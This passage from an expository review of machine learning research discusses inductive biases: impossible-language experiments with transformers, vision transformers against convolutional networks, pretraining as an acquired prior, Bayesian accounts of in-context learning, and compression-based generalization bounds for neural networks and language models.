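Most of these changes are reversible, which makes the comparison informative. Suppose "dogs bark" makes up 5% of all two-word sentences in English. "Bark dogs" then makes up 5% in the reversed language, and in both languages the probability of the first word times the probability of the second given the first is 0.05. A learner that knew each language perfectly would therefore have the same perplexity on English and on any reversible rearrangement of it, so a gap must come from the learner or from how much it has to learn. Random shuffling is different because it adds uncertainty that no learner could remove.

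Kallini and colleagues attribute the gap to information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. Fully reversing a sentence keeps every pair of words the same distance apart, and GPT-2 learned reversed English almost as well as normal English. Listing every other word first moves neighbours about half a sentence apart, and the result was harder to learn. The results held when the researchers removed the position encodings. They think the preference for locality comes from training the model to predict each next token, so it may depend more on the task than on attention.

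### More languages and larger models

Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on several languages besides English and found in *Anything Goes?* (2025) that real languages tended to be easier to learn than impossible ones, though the two groups overlapped. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three.

*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) compared each of nine languages with six altered versions of itself. The text came from Wikipedia, with 90 million tokens each for Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. The real language was easier on average in 28 of the 54 pairs, close to the 27 expected by chance. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder. Full reversal made only two harder, as did swapping the first and third words of each sentence.

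This is good evidence that GPT-2 has no general preference for possible languages. But counting pairs gives a near-tie the same weight as a large gap, and most of the learning curves nearly coincided. Swapping two words in a long sentence also leaves most of it intact. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenization and training settings differed from the earlier studies' and could have changed the pattern, but they argue that a sound measure of how easily a model learns shouldn't depend on such details.

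Size matters too, according to Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. They trained GPT-2 and larger models on English and its altered versions and calculated how much each alteration raised perplexity:

| Alteration | GPT-2 (114 million parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
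| Every other word, then the rest | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Verb ending moved four words | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Reversal from a random point on | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Full reversal | 1% | −0.5% | not reported |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely less on word order and more on meaning, and so can learn most impossible languages. But the larger models were already pretrained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, and the experiment only fine-tuned them, so it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. The three columns also come from different model families. Within the Qwen family, the gap for the fixed shuffle was 22% at 0.5 billion parameters, 23% at 7 billion and 17% at 14 billion. Scale reduced the smaller gaps more convincingly than the larger ones.

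Few of these studies vary the architecture. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) compared GPT-2 with LSTMs and found that GPT-2 learned ordinary English better than reversed English, while the LSTMs showed little difference. The study ran each condition only once, and the large effect of reversal on GPT-2 conflicts with the other studies, so this is weak evidence for a bias specific to transformers.

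### Does the bias have to be human?

In a 2025 article, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald cited several of these experiments as evidence that transformers have biases aligned with human language, namely information locality and low sensitivity. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and the computer scientist Jeff Mitchell drew the opposite conclusion in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025). They point out that language models learn several impossible languages, including reversed ones, about as easily as real ones. They argue that the difficult languages are either random or more complex. A fixed shuffle for each sentence length creates a separate language for each length, and any learner would find many languages harder than one.

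The objection is right about random shuffles but weaker for fixed ones. A list of the word orders for every sentence length up to 50 takes fewer than 5,000 bits, which is very little compared with a corpus of millions of words. Having to learn this list would barely slow a learner that found short descriptions efficiently. GPT-2's difficulty with fixed shuffles therefore reveals a bias, though not necessarily one that people share.

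Bowers and Mitchell also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that every learner must do badly on something. They argue that a model's failure on some impossible languages is therefore not evidence for a human-like bias, and that its success on others is evidence against one. But the theorems don't determine which languages a learner will do badly on, so as far as they go, a model could have done badly on English and well on shuffled English.

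In their 2026 reply, Futrell and Mahowald argue that a bias can be useful without excluding impossible languages. They describe the biases of large networks as a collection of soft constraints, many useful far beyond language, and don't claim that models share every human bias. They also doubt that human biases exclude impossible languages. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

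The two sides are partly answering different questions. A model of the human mind should have difficulty learning languages that people have difficulty learning, so a transformer's ease in learning reversed English counts against it as such a model. But a transformer's bias can explain why it predicts English well as long as the bias favours English over the many alternatives that would fit the training text equally well but predict new text badly. Reversed English isn't one of those alternatives, because it doesn't fit English text.

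Locality is also only part of what linguists mean by structure. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues hadn't compared their impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on constituents, the phrases that behave as single units. For example, a rule that places a verb ending after the next whole phrase would be a fairer comparison for one that counts four words. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, respond by asking which kinds of model would learn the phrase-based rule more easily. Because today's models retain long stretches of earlier text almost perfectly, they also suggest limiting this memory, which might strengthen the models' preference for local patterns.

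Bowers and Mitchell also object that language models need many orders of magnitude more text than a child hears. One would expect this of a learner whose prior spreads its probability over far more languages than people can speak. Futrell and Mahowald accept that human priors may be innate and specific to language, but argue that these priors could be soft preferences instead of strict limits on which grammars a child can learn.

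## Can data replace a built-in prior?

Language models make up for a broad prior by training on large amounts of text. This trade-off is easier to study in vision, because researchers can take networks that build in strong, weak or almost no assumptions about images, train them on the same photographs, and compare how many each needs.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied an almost unmodified transformer to images. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, converts each patch to a vector with one matrix multiplication, and processes the vectors as it would words. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 image becomes 196 patches. The design uses the two-dimensional layout only to cut up the image and to adjust to images of a different size. The position vectors added to the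 patch vectors start with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network must learn that from the training images.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained networks on large labelled collections, then measured their accuracy on other tasks, including ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When ImageNet was also the pretraining data, convolutional ResNets did better than transformers. The researchers then pretrained on random subsets of a private Google collection of 303 million images. With 9 million images, a vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar computational cost, but with 90 million it did better. When pretrained on the whole collection, the largest transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large ResNet. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

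The trained transformers had learned some of what convolution builds in. Neighbouring patches had similar position vectors, as did patches in the same row or column. Some attention heads in the early layers drew only on nearby patches, though others drew on most of the image. This local attention was less pronounced when a ResNet processed the image first, which suggests that the local heads function similarly to early convolutional layers.

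Networks with intermediate assumptions need intermediate amounts of data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Flexible Inductive Bias via Progressive Reparameterization Scheduling*, trained several designs on random fractions of ImageNet:

| Network | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 13.9% | 42.0% | 52.2% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| ResT (transformer with convolutional layers) | 11.2% | 42.9% | 52.9% | 73.0% | 77.0% |
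| ConViT (attention that starts out as convolution) | 6.1% | 26.9% | 42.9% | 68.2% | 73.1% |
| DeiT (plain vision transformer) | 6.4% | 24.8% | 38.6% | 67.0% | 72.2% |

ResT overtakes the ResNet with about 65,000 training images, while ConViT and DeiT need somewhere between 130,000 and 640,000. DeiT has fewer than half as many parameters as the ResNet, so model size doesn't explain its lead on the full data.

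These crossing points are far below the tens of millions of images in the 2020 experiments. The later study trained every network with DeiT's methods, which include heavy data augmentation, while Dosovitskiy and colleagues deliberately added no extra regularisation in their subset experiments. So the number of images needed to replace convolution isn't fixed, and probably depends partly on how heavily they are augmented.

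Later work also questioned whether transformers gain more from large data sets. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) gradually modernised a ResNet with design choices from vision transformers. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, is purely convolutional and competed well with transformers in accuracy and scalability. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images. Their largest network reached 90.3% on ImageNet after about 110,000 hours of processor time, and 90.4% with more augmentation. They estimated that a published vision transformer that scored 90.2% would have taken 120,000 hours on the same processors.

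The comparison was not fully controlled, because Smith and colleagues took the transformers' scores from other papers, which used a slightly different version of the image collection. But it suggests that training on billions of images can largely make up for the lack of a convolutional prior, and that having the prior, which is roughly right, does not hold a network back much.

### What the strongest vision models use now

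The leading general-purpose vision models of 2025 and 2026 are mostly transformers. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) connected 70 pretrained vision networks to each of three small language models and tested the combinations on 11 benchmarks. Vision transformers from the SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families, which learn from images with captions, consistently ranked highest. Only one of the 70 networks was a ConvNeXt, so the ranking reflects developers' choices more than the potential of convolution. Smith and colleagues point out that transformers also have a practical advantage, because similar components can handle both text and images.

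A model can also lose the locality it has learned from data. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained one of the largest of these models, a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters, mainly on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images from Instagram. Longer training kept improving its classification of whole pictures, but after about 200,000 steps it became worse at marking out the objects within them. The vectors for patches had become less local, so a patch's vector could closely resemble those of unrelated patches elsewhere in the picture.

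Siméoni and colleagues restored locality by adding a term to the loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network. The locality still came from data, since the earlier copy had learned it. But the original training objective alone didn't preserve it, even with more than a billion images, so they had to add a soft preference for it.

Architecture still matters when pretraining is limited. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compares networks' internal responses with activity in the brain's visual areas. With little pretraining, a convolutional network modelled on the brain matched this activity well, and vision transformers matched it less well. With more pretraining, the gaps narrowed and some transformers overtook the convolutional network.

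### How far a fully connected network can go

Vision transformers still cut images into patches and process every patch with the same weights. A fully connected network makes no such assumptions. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, pretrained such networks on about 12 million labelled images and then fine-tuned them, meaning that they continued training on a smaller data set:

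| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no pretraining or augmentation | 58.1% | 8.7% |
| Fully connected, augmentation only | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| Fully connected, pretraining without augmentation | 69.9% | 15.2% |
| Fully connected, pretraining with augmentation | 91.5% | 38.7% |
| The same with twice the depth, averaged over 100 crops of each test image | 95.5% | 51.5% |
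| ResNet-18, augmentation only | 93.2% | 69.7% |

Zhang and colleagues' fully connected network had reached only 52% on CIFAR-10, but scale later made up for the missing built-in assumptions. This took 240 times as many images as the 50,000 that the ResNet trained on. On ImageNet, the best fully connected network stayed far behind. Its score rose to 58% with the "ReaL" labels, which allow several correct answers when a photograph shows several objects.

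Averaging over crops raised ImageNet accuracy by about 8 points, which helps explain the difference. Objects in CIFAR-10 are usually centred, while those in ImageNet often aren't, and Bachmann and colleagues infer from the gain that fully connected networks have trouble locating the object. A convolutional network with pooling has less need to learn how to do this.

Extra data accounted for only part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, augmentation alone helped more than adding 12 million images without it. People choose the augmentations, so they put some of the missing prior into the training set.

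Bachmann and colleagues also calculated how best to divide a fixed amount of computation, C, between parameters and training examples. The ideal number of parameters grew as C^0.35 and the ideal number of examples as C^0.65. With 100 times the computation, a fully connected network should therefore have about 5 times the parameters and 20 times the examples. For transformers trained on text, earlier work had found that both should grow about tenfold.

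### Learning to be local

A fully connected network could in principle learn to be convolutional. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) measured which part of convolution matters most. An eight-layer convolutional network reached 88.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Giving each position its own weights lowered this to 86.1%, and connecting every unit to the whole image lowered it further to 64.8%. Locality therefore accounted for almost 90% of the gap, and weight sharing for the rest.

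Neyshabur then trained a shallower fully connected network with β-LASSO, which pushes weights towards zero and removes the smallest. The network reached 85.2%, and the connections that survived were mostly local. β-LASSO favours networks with few connections, which have short descriptions, but it has no rule about images, so the photographs determine which connections it keeps.

*Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) trained a fully connected network with an added preference for equal weights. The network learned small patterns that recurred at different positions, much like the filters of a convolutional network. However, these experiments used heavily augmented images, and shifted copies of an image contain information about which pixels are neighbours.

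In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt investigated what the data must contain for locality to emerge. They trained fully connected networks to distinguish artificial patterns whose correlations extended over different distances. When the patterns had sharp edges, many hidden units learned to respond to small regions. When they replaced the patterns with Gaussian noise that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels, these local units didn't form. Pairwise correlations were therefore not enough to produce locality in this task, although they explain much of the locality that Lukoianov and colleagues found in image generators.

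### Pretraining as the acquisition of a prior

Pretraining changes a network's prior without changing its architecture, because later training starts from different parameters. In Bayesian terms, the posterior from the first data set becomes the prior for the next.

In the linear model with training inputs (1, 2) and target 5, gradient descent from weights (0, 0) predicted 1 for the new input (1, 0). Suppose an earlier task had left the weights at (4, 0) instead. Gradient descent then ends at (4.2, 0.4), the nearest exact fit, and predicts 4.2. The architecture, the training example and the algorithm are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the earlier task. (The comparison with Bayes is loose, because pretraining usually supplies a single starting point and no measure of how firmly to hold to it.)

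Models that combine images and text provide a test on a larger scale. Many pass the image through a pretrained vision transformer, called an encoder, before it reaches the language model. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) compared this design with one that feeds image patches into the language model through a single matrix. It measured how much worse each model predicted the accompanying text when the patches were shuffled, which shows how much the model had learned from their arrangement.

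On images of documents, shuffling raised the loss by 0.70 with the pretrained encoder and by 0.06 without it. An increase of 0.70 roughly halves the probability of each correct token. When the answer contained digits from the document, the image raised accuracy on those digits from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by 2 to 3 points without it.

Ge and colleagues then trained the same encoder architecture from random weights, together with a smaller language model. Over 8 billion tokens, it learned no more from the arrangement than the single matrix did. The pretrained encoder's advantage at this stage therefore came from its weights, not its architecture.

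More data may eventually replace this acquired prior too. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained models with and without a visual encoder at 11 sizes. At the largest compute budget, those without one needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss on image-and-text data, and the gap was shrinking. Extending the trend, they predict the gap will close at around 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, less than a thousandth of what recent flagship models use. They expect it to close earliest for science and mathematics questions, which depend mostly on language, and much later for captions, screenshots and scanned text.

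That forecast is an extrapolation, but large models without encoders already exist. Gemma 4 12B, an open model, replaces the encoder with "a single matrix multiplication, positional embedding and normalizations", according to Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. Ge and colleagues found that shuffling document images raised the loss by 0.53 to 0.76 for Gemma and two other model families without encoders, and by 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders.

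### Training a network on a stated prior

Pretraining on photographs gives a network a prior that nobody wrote down. Samuel Müller and colleagues showed in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) that pretraining can also give a network a prior that somebody did write down. They call the result a prior-fitted network, and it works as follows:

1. Draw a task at random from the stated prior, for example by drawing a function.
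2. Use the task to generate a small data set, and hide some of its labels.
3. Give a transformer the labelled examples and the unlabelled inputs, and adjust its weights to make the hidden labels more probable.
4. Repeat this with a very large number of tasks.
5. Give the trained transformer a real data set in the same form, and read off its predictions without training it further.

The small unit with two inputs shows why this approximates Bayesian prediction. Suppose we draw the tasks from its prior. Among tasks in which three inputs are labelled +, the fourth is also labelled + in 4 out of 7. A transformer trained with the usual loss, −log of the probability it gave to the correct label, minimises its average loss by giving + a probability of 4/7, the same probability that Bayes' rule gave. With enough capacity and training, it learns to go directly from a data set to the prediction that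 averages over the posterior, without listing the functions that fit or calculating a marginal likelihood.

The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables. Its prior generates artificial tables from random networks of cause and effect, in which some columns depend on others. Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that TabPFN outperformed earlier methods on data sets with up to 10,000 rows. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest alternatives tuned for four hours. Among successors released in 2025, TabPFN-2.5 accepts up to 50,000 rows, and a related model, TabICL, accepts up to 500,000.

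TabPFN's designers put their assumptions into the program that generates the training tables, so the data carry a built-in prior instead of replacing one. If real tables have a structure that the program rarely produces, TabPFN can predict poorly even if it perfectly approximates the Bayesian answer under that prior.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Large language models do something similar without anyone designing it. Given a few examples of a task in the prompt, they can often complete a new one with no change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that the model is inferring a hidden "concept", such as the topic and format of a document. Pretraining text contains many documents, each with its own concept, so predicting the next word well requires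 working out which concept applies. The prediction is then

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over concepts. Pretraining supplies the prior over concepts, and each example in the prompt is further evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that this can work for a simplified kind of artificial text, and small transformers and LSTMs trained on such text did learn in context.

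*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), by Allan Raventós and colleagues, found a limit to this account. They trained transformers on linear regression problems drawn from a fixed pool. With a small pool, the transformers behaved like a Bayesian whose prior contained only the problems in the pool. With a large enough pool, they outperformed that Bayesian on new problems and came close to the best method for a prior covering all linear problems. Because they generalised beyond their training distribution, something other than the training tasks must have contributed to their prior.

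In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested full-size language models against a rule that any Bayesian must obey. When the order of the examples carries no information, imagining the next observation shouldn't change the prediction on average. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then after three heads in three tosses, the probability of another is 4/5. A fourth head would raise it to 5/6, and a tail would lower it to 4/6. The average is 4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6 = 4/5.

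The language models broke this rule in several experiments, and their uncertainty didn't shrink with more examples in the way Bayesian updating requires. This is strong evidence against exact Bayesian inference in those models. A looser version could still be true, in which pretraining biases a model toward some tasks and the prompt shifts that bias.

### Giving a network a prior for language

Artificial data can also give a network a prior for language, as Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths showed in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They started with a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, and made simple rules more probable than complicated ones. They repeatedly drew a language from this prior, trained an LSTM on a few of its strings, and adjusted the LSTM's starting weights so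 that it would learn the next language better. After thousands of languages, the starting weights encoded much of the prior.

The network could then learn new formal languages from a few examples about as well as a Bayesian program with the same prior, and much faster. Unlike that program, it could also learn from millions of words of English spoken to children, and it did slightly better on them than a network with ordinary starting weights. A small gain is to be expected with that much English, since a prior matters most when examples are few.

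Michael Hu and colleagues tried a simpler method in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025). They trained a transformer briefly on a formal language before training it on ordinary text. The most useful formal languages consisted of brackets that must match over long distances, as a verb must match its subject. A model with 1 billion parameters, normally trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of text, reached the same loss with 33% fewer tokens in total. It also did better on grammar tests. Brackets have no vocabulary or meaning, so the saving must come from structure that they share with language. Attention heads that formed during the bracket training remained important for grammar afterwards.

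### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case against built-in knowledge in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built what they knew about the problem into their systems, which helped at first and satisfied them. Later, general methods that could use much more computation overtook those systems. Sutton advises building in methods that can discover structure rather than the structure people have already discovered.

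Smith and colleagues cite this lesson to explain why convolutional networks and transformers performed alike, arguing that computation and data mattered more than the choice between them. But they limit the claim to "sensibly designed" models, those that are expressive enough and train stably. Sutton's own example of progress in vision is deep convolutional networks, which replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

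The usual reply is that weaker assumptions are still assumptions, and by the counting argument no learner can generalise without any. A vision transformer still applies the same weights to every patch, and β-LASSO still favours networks with few connections. Sutton's argument is consistent with this, because a method for discovering structure also favours some structures over others. The practical disagreement is about how specific the assumptions should be, which depends on how much data will be available.

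When data are scarce, researchers often rely on pretraining to supply a prior. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) compares convolutional networks with vision transformers on microscope images of cells. Earlier work had found that convolutional networks did better on this task and credited their local bias. Pretraining greatly improved both kinds of network. The results without pretraining didn't support a strong claim that convolution suits these images better, so the earlier gap may have come more from how the networks were pretrained than from their architecture.

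## Can a good prior guarantee low error on new data?

Learning theory can sometimes turn a network's prior, whether from its architecture or from pretraining, into a guaranteed upper bound on the error on new data. The bound gets lower as the prior probability of the learned function rises.

### Where the guarantee comes from

A function's true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example, and its training error is the share of the n training examples that it mislabels. If the function was chosen before seeing any data, and the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, then by Hoeffding's inequality the true error exceeds the training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). With 1,000 examples and t = 0.05, this probability is less than 1%.

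This argument fails for a trained network, because training picks the function after seeing the data, and some of the many candidates will fit by luck. The solution is to cover all the candidates at once. Fix a prior P before seeing the data, and give each function h a margin t just wide enough that its chance of exceeding it is at most δ × P(h). The prior probabilities add up to at most 1, so the chance that any function exceeds its margin is at most δ. Solving e^(−2nt²) = δP(h) gives the margin. If P(h) = 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of h's description in some fixed code, then with probability at least 1 − δ

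true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The bound holds for every function at once, including the one that training finds. Wilson calls it the countable-hypothesis bound because it requires a list of possible functions. It applies to neural networks because computers store each weight with finite precision.

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. With δ = 0.05, a network compressed to 400,000 bits (50 kilobytes) has a true error at most 0.33 above its training error. For a network stored as 100 million 32-bit numbers (3.2 billion bits), the bound on that gap is 29, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Theorists call a bound vacuous if it is no better than the error from guessing.

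The formula depends on the description of the function the network found, not on how many functions it could compute. Random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take about 166,000 bits to write down, and almost none of these labellings have a much shorter description. A network that fits them therefore needs about as many bits, which makes the gap about 1.07, too large to guarantee anything. Older measures such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension depend on everything a network could fit, so they give the same value for real and random labels.

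The prior in the bound can differ from the network's own. Wilson notes that any prior fixed in advance gives a valid bound, and a bad choice only makes the bound looser. Researchers usually base the prior on a compression scheme rather than on how often random weights produce a function. A tight bound of this kind shows that the trained network has a short description, but it doesn't directly measure the architecture's prior.

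### From one function to many

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") cover a learner that draws its function from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give a standard version:

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

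The averages are over Q, and KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the prior. Suppose Q is spread evenly over 1,024 functions that each have prior probability 2⁻²⁰. Describing one of them takes 20 bits, but any of the 1,024 is acceptable, which saves 10 bits. The divergence is therefore 10 bits (6.9 in the formula's natural-logarithm units).

Guess-and-check samples a function from the prior restricted to those that fit the training set S. When Q is this restricted prior, the training error is zero and the divergence from the original prior is exactly ln(1/P(S)), where P(S) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels under the prior. A higher P(S) therefore gives a smaller upper bound on the error of a typical draw.

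For example, with 10,000 training examples from two equally common classes and δ = 0.05, a uniform prior over labellings gives a marginal likelihood of 2^(−10,000) and an error bound of 0.59, which is worse than the 0.5 error rate of guessing. If the marginal likelihood is 2^(−1,000), the bound falls to 0.19. A prior reaches that likelihood if it gives each training label a probability of about 0.93, on average, given the labels before it.

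This version comes closest to testing the architecture's prior. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, used a Gaussian process to estimate it for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on two-class versions of handwritten digits, clothing photographs and CIFAR-10. The bound ranked the data sets correctly by difficulty, fell roughly as the error did with more training data, and rose steadily as they corrupted more of the labels.

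Measures computed from the trained weights did worse. One of them, the path norm, varied by several orders of magnitude with the choice of optimiser or learning rate, though the test error hardly changed. Another, based on how far the trained weights are from zero, was nearly the same for all three data sets.

However, the marginal-likelihood bound applies to a function drawn at random from the posterior, not to the network that gradient descent returns. The Gaussian process also leaves out feature learning, and the bound can't account for the choice of optimiser. Zhang and Louis therefore treat the bound as a reference point for judging other measures.

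### Compressed image classifiers

Researchers need a short description of a particular network to bound its error. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) compressed ordinary trained networks and obtained the first informative error bound for ImageNet, 96.5%, where guessing gives 99.9%. The paper describes its bounds as "far from tight".

Lotfi and colleagues made compression part of training. They started from random weights and let training move them only along a limited number of random directions. A short seed number is enough to regenerate the starting weights and the directions, so the description needs only the distance moved along each direction. They rounded these distances to a few values and compressed the result. All the bounds below hold with 95% confidence:

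| Data set | Bound on error | Bound when starting from a pretrained network | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 11.6% | 9.0% | 90% |
| Clothing photographs | 32.8% | 28.2% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 35.1% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 94.6% | 81.3% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | not reported | 99.9% |

The digit classifier took up 0.38 kilobytes, about as much as 380 characters of text. The ImageNet network took up 46.3 kilobytes, close to the 400,000 bits in the earlier example. The simple formula allows a gap of about 0.32 at that size, so most of the 93.5% comes from the compressed network's training error, which must be around 60% or more.

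These bounds therefore don't apply to the networks that people use, or to networks that fit their training data exactly. Zhang and Louis found that, as the training set grew, the compressed networks' training error rose towards their test error, while the divergence term hardly changed. They argue that such a bound may reflect the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalises. Wilson replies that networks trained along a limited number of directions often perform nearly as well as the originals. That may hold for easier data sets, but on ImageNet the compressed network performs far worse than the original.

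Pretraining improves the bounds because the description only has to cover the change from the pretrained weights. The same approach can produce much tighter bounds without pretraining on other data. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on part of CIFAR-10, used it as the starting point for the prior, and obtained an error bound of 16.6% from the remaining images. Wilson cites this figure as evidence that the bounds can be surprisingly tight. But Lotfi and colleagues argue that bounds of this kind explain little, because nearly all the learning happens while constructing the prior, and the bound then amounts to a test on held-out images.

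### Language models

Language models pose two extra problems. The words in a document aren't independent, and the usual loss, −log of the probability given to the correct token, has no upper limit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues treated each document as one example and mixed a small uniform probability into every prediction, which caps the loss. They trained a heavily compressed version of GPT-2, which had 124 million parameters before compression.

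Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted each token, instead of each document, as a data point. This makes n far larger, so the models need much less compression. They used publicly available Llama 2 models, whose weights had been rounded to 2 bits after training, and a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. In the table, an error means the model's most probable next token is wrong.

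| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary training, by documents | 70.76 | 100% |
| GPT-2, compressed training, by documents | 12.12 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2, rounded after training, by tokens | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, by tokens | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters, by tokens | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Guessing | about 15 | 99.99% |

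The compressed GPT-2 from 2023 is too inaccurate to be useful in practice. Its loss on new text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary version, and its output was often ungrammatical. The rounded Llama models write good text and are much closer to the models people use.

The token bounds, though, cover only new next tokens after passages from the data set, not new passages. They still guarantee more than memorisation, because many passages have several plausible continuations. They also go beyond simple word statistics, since the best bound for a model that predicts from only the last token or two was 10.5 bits, against 7.6 for GPT-2.

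For Llama 2, the guarantee comes more from the amount of training text than from any preference for simple functions. Seven billion weights at 2 bits each take 14 billion bits, which with 1.2 trillion tokens bounds the gap between training error and error on new data at about 0.06. At 16 bits per weight, the bound would still be only 0.18. The larger model has ten times as many weights, which raises the bound at 2 bits per weight to about 0.20. These models have far fewer parameters than training tokens, so the result is weak evidence about overparameterised networks.

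*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a tighter bound that accounts for how much the loss varies between tokens. The paper applies it to Pythia, a family of open research models, with weights rounded to 4 bits and about 20 training tokens per parameter. In a typical example with 3-bit weights, the gap is at most 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats and guessing gives a loss of about 11, so the bound is informative.

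The gap shrank as the models grew, even though the number of tokens per parameter stayed the same, because larger models' losses varied less and rounding reduced their accuracy less. Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information each model had absorbed by adding up how far its loss during training exceeded its final loss. The estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, while the training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so larger models absorbed less information per token.

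### Why a large model need not overfit

Wilson uses these bounds to argue that the success of overparameterised networks is unsurprising, provided they have a soft inductive bias towards functions that suit the data. In his example of a high-order polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, the penalty can take the form

γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + γ²w₂² + …, with γ greater than 1

Suppose the polynomial has order 15 and the training data are the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any polynomial with w₀ = 0 and the other weights adding up to 1 fits exactly. With γ = 10, the exact fit with the smallest penalty is 0.9x + 0.09x² + 0.009x³ + …, which is close to the straight line y = x. At x = 2 it predicts 2.25. If the penalty is the same at every order (γ = 1), the smallest-penalty fit gives all 15 terms a weight of 1/15 and predicts about 4,369 there. Both models have 16 parameters and can represent the same functions, so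 they differ only in which exact fit the penalty favors.

Wilson compared three polynomials on data from simple and complicated functions: one of order 2, an ordinary one of order 15, and one of order 15 with the increasing penalty. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two at every training-set size. It behaved like the order-2 polynomial when there were few examples and could use its higher-order terms when there were many.

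The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with smaller variance for higher-order terms, so the same preference affects the marginal likelihood. In a standard textbook by Christopher Bishop, the marginal likelihood favours a polynomial of intermediate order. Wilson attributes this to a prior with equal variance for every coefficient, under which a high-order polynomial rarely produces realistic data. With a suitable prior, the marginal likelihood can favour a polynomial of any order.

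The example shows that having many parameters doesn't by itself cause overfitting. But nobody chose a neural network's implicit prior the way Wilson chose the polynomial's penalty, so the example doesn't show that networks have a suitable preference.

### What a bound leaves unexplained

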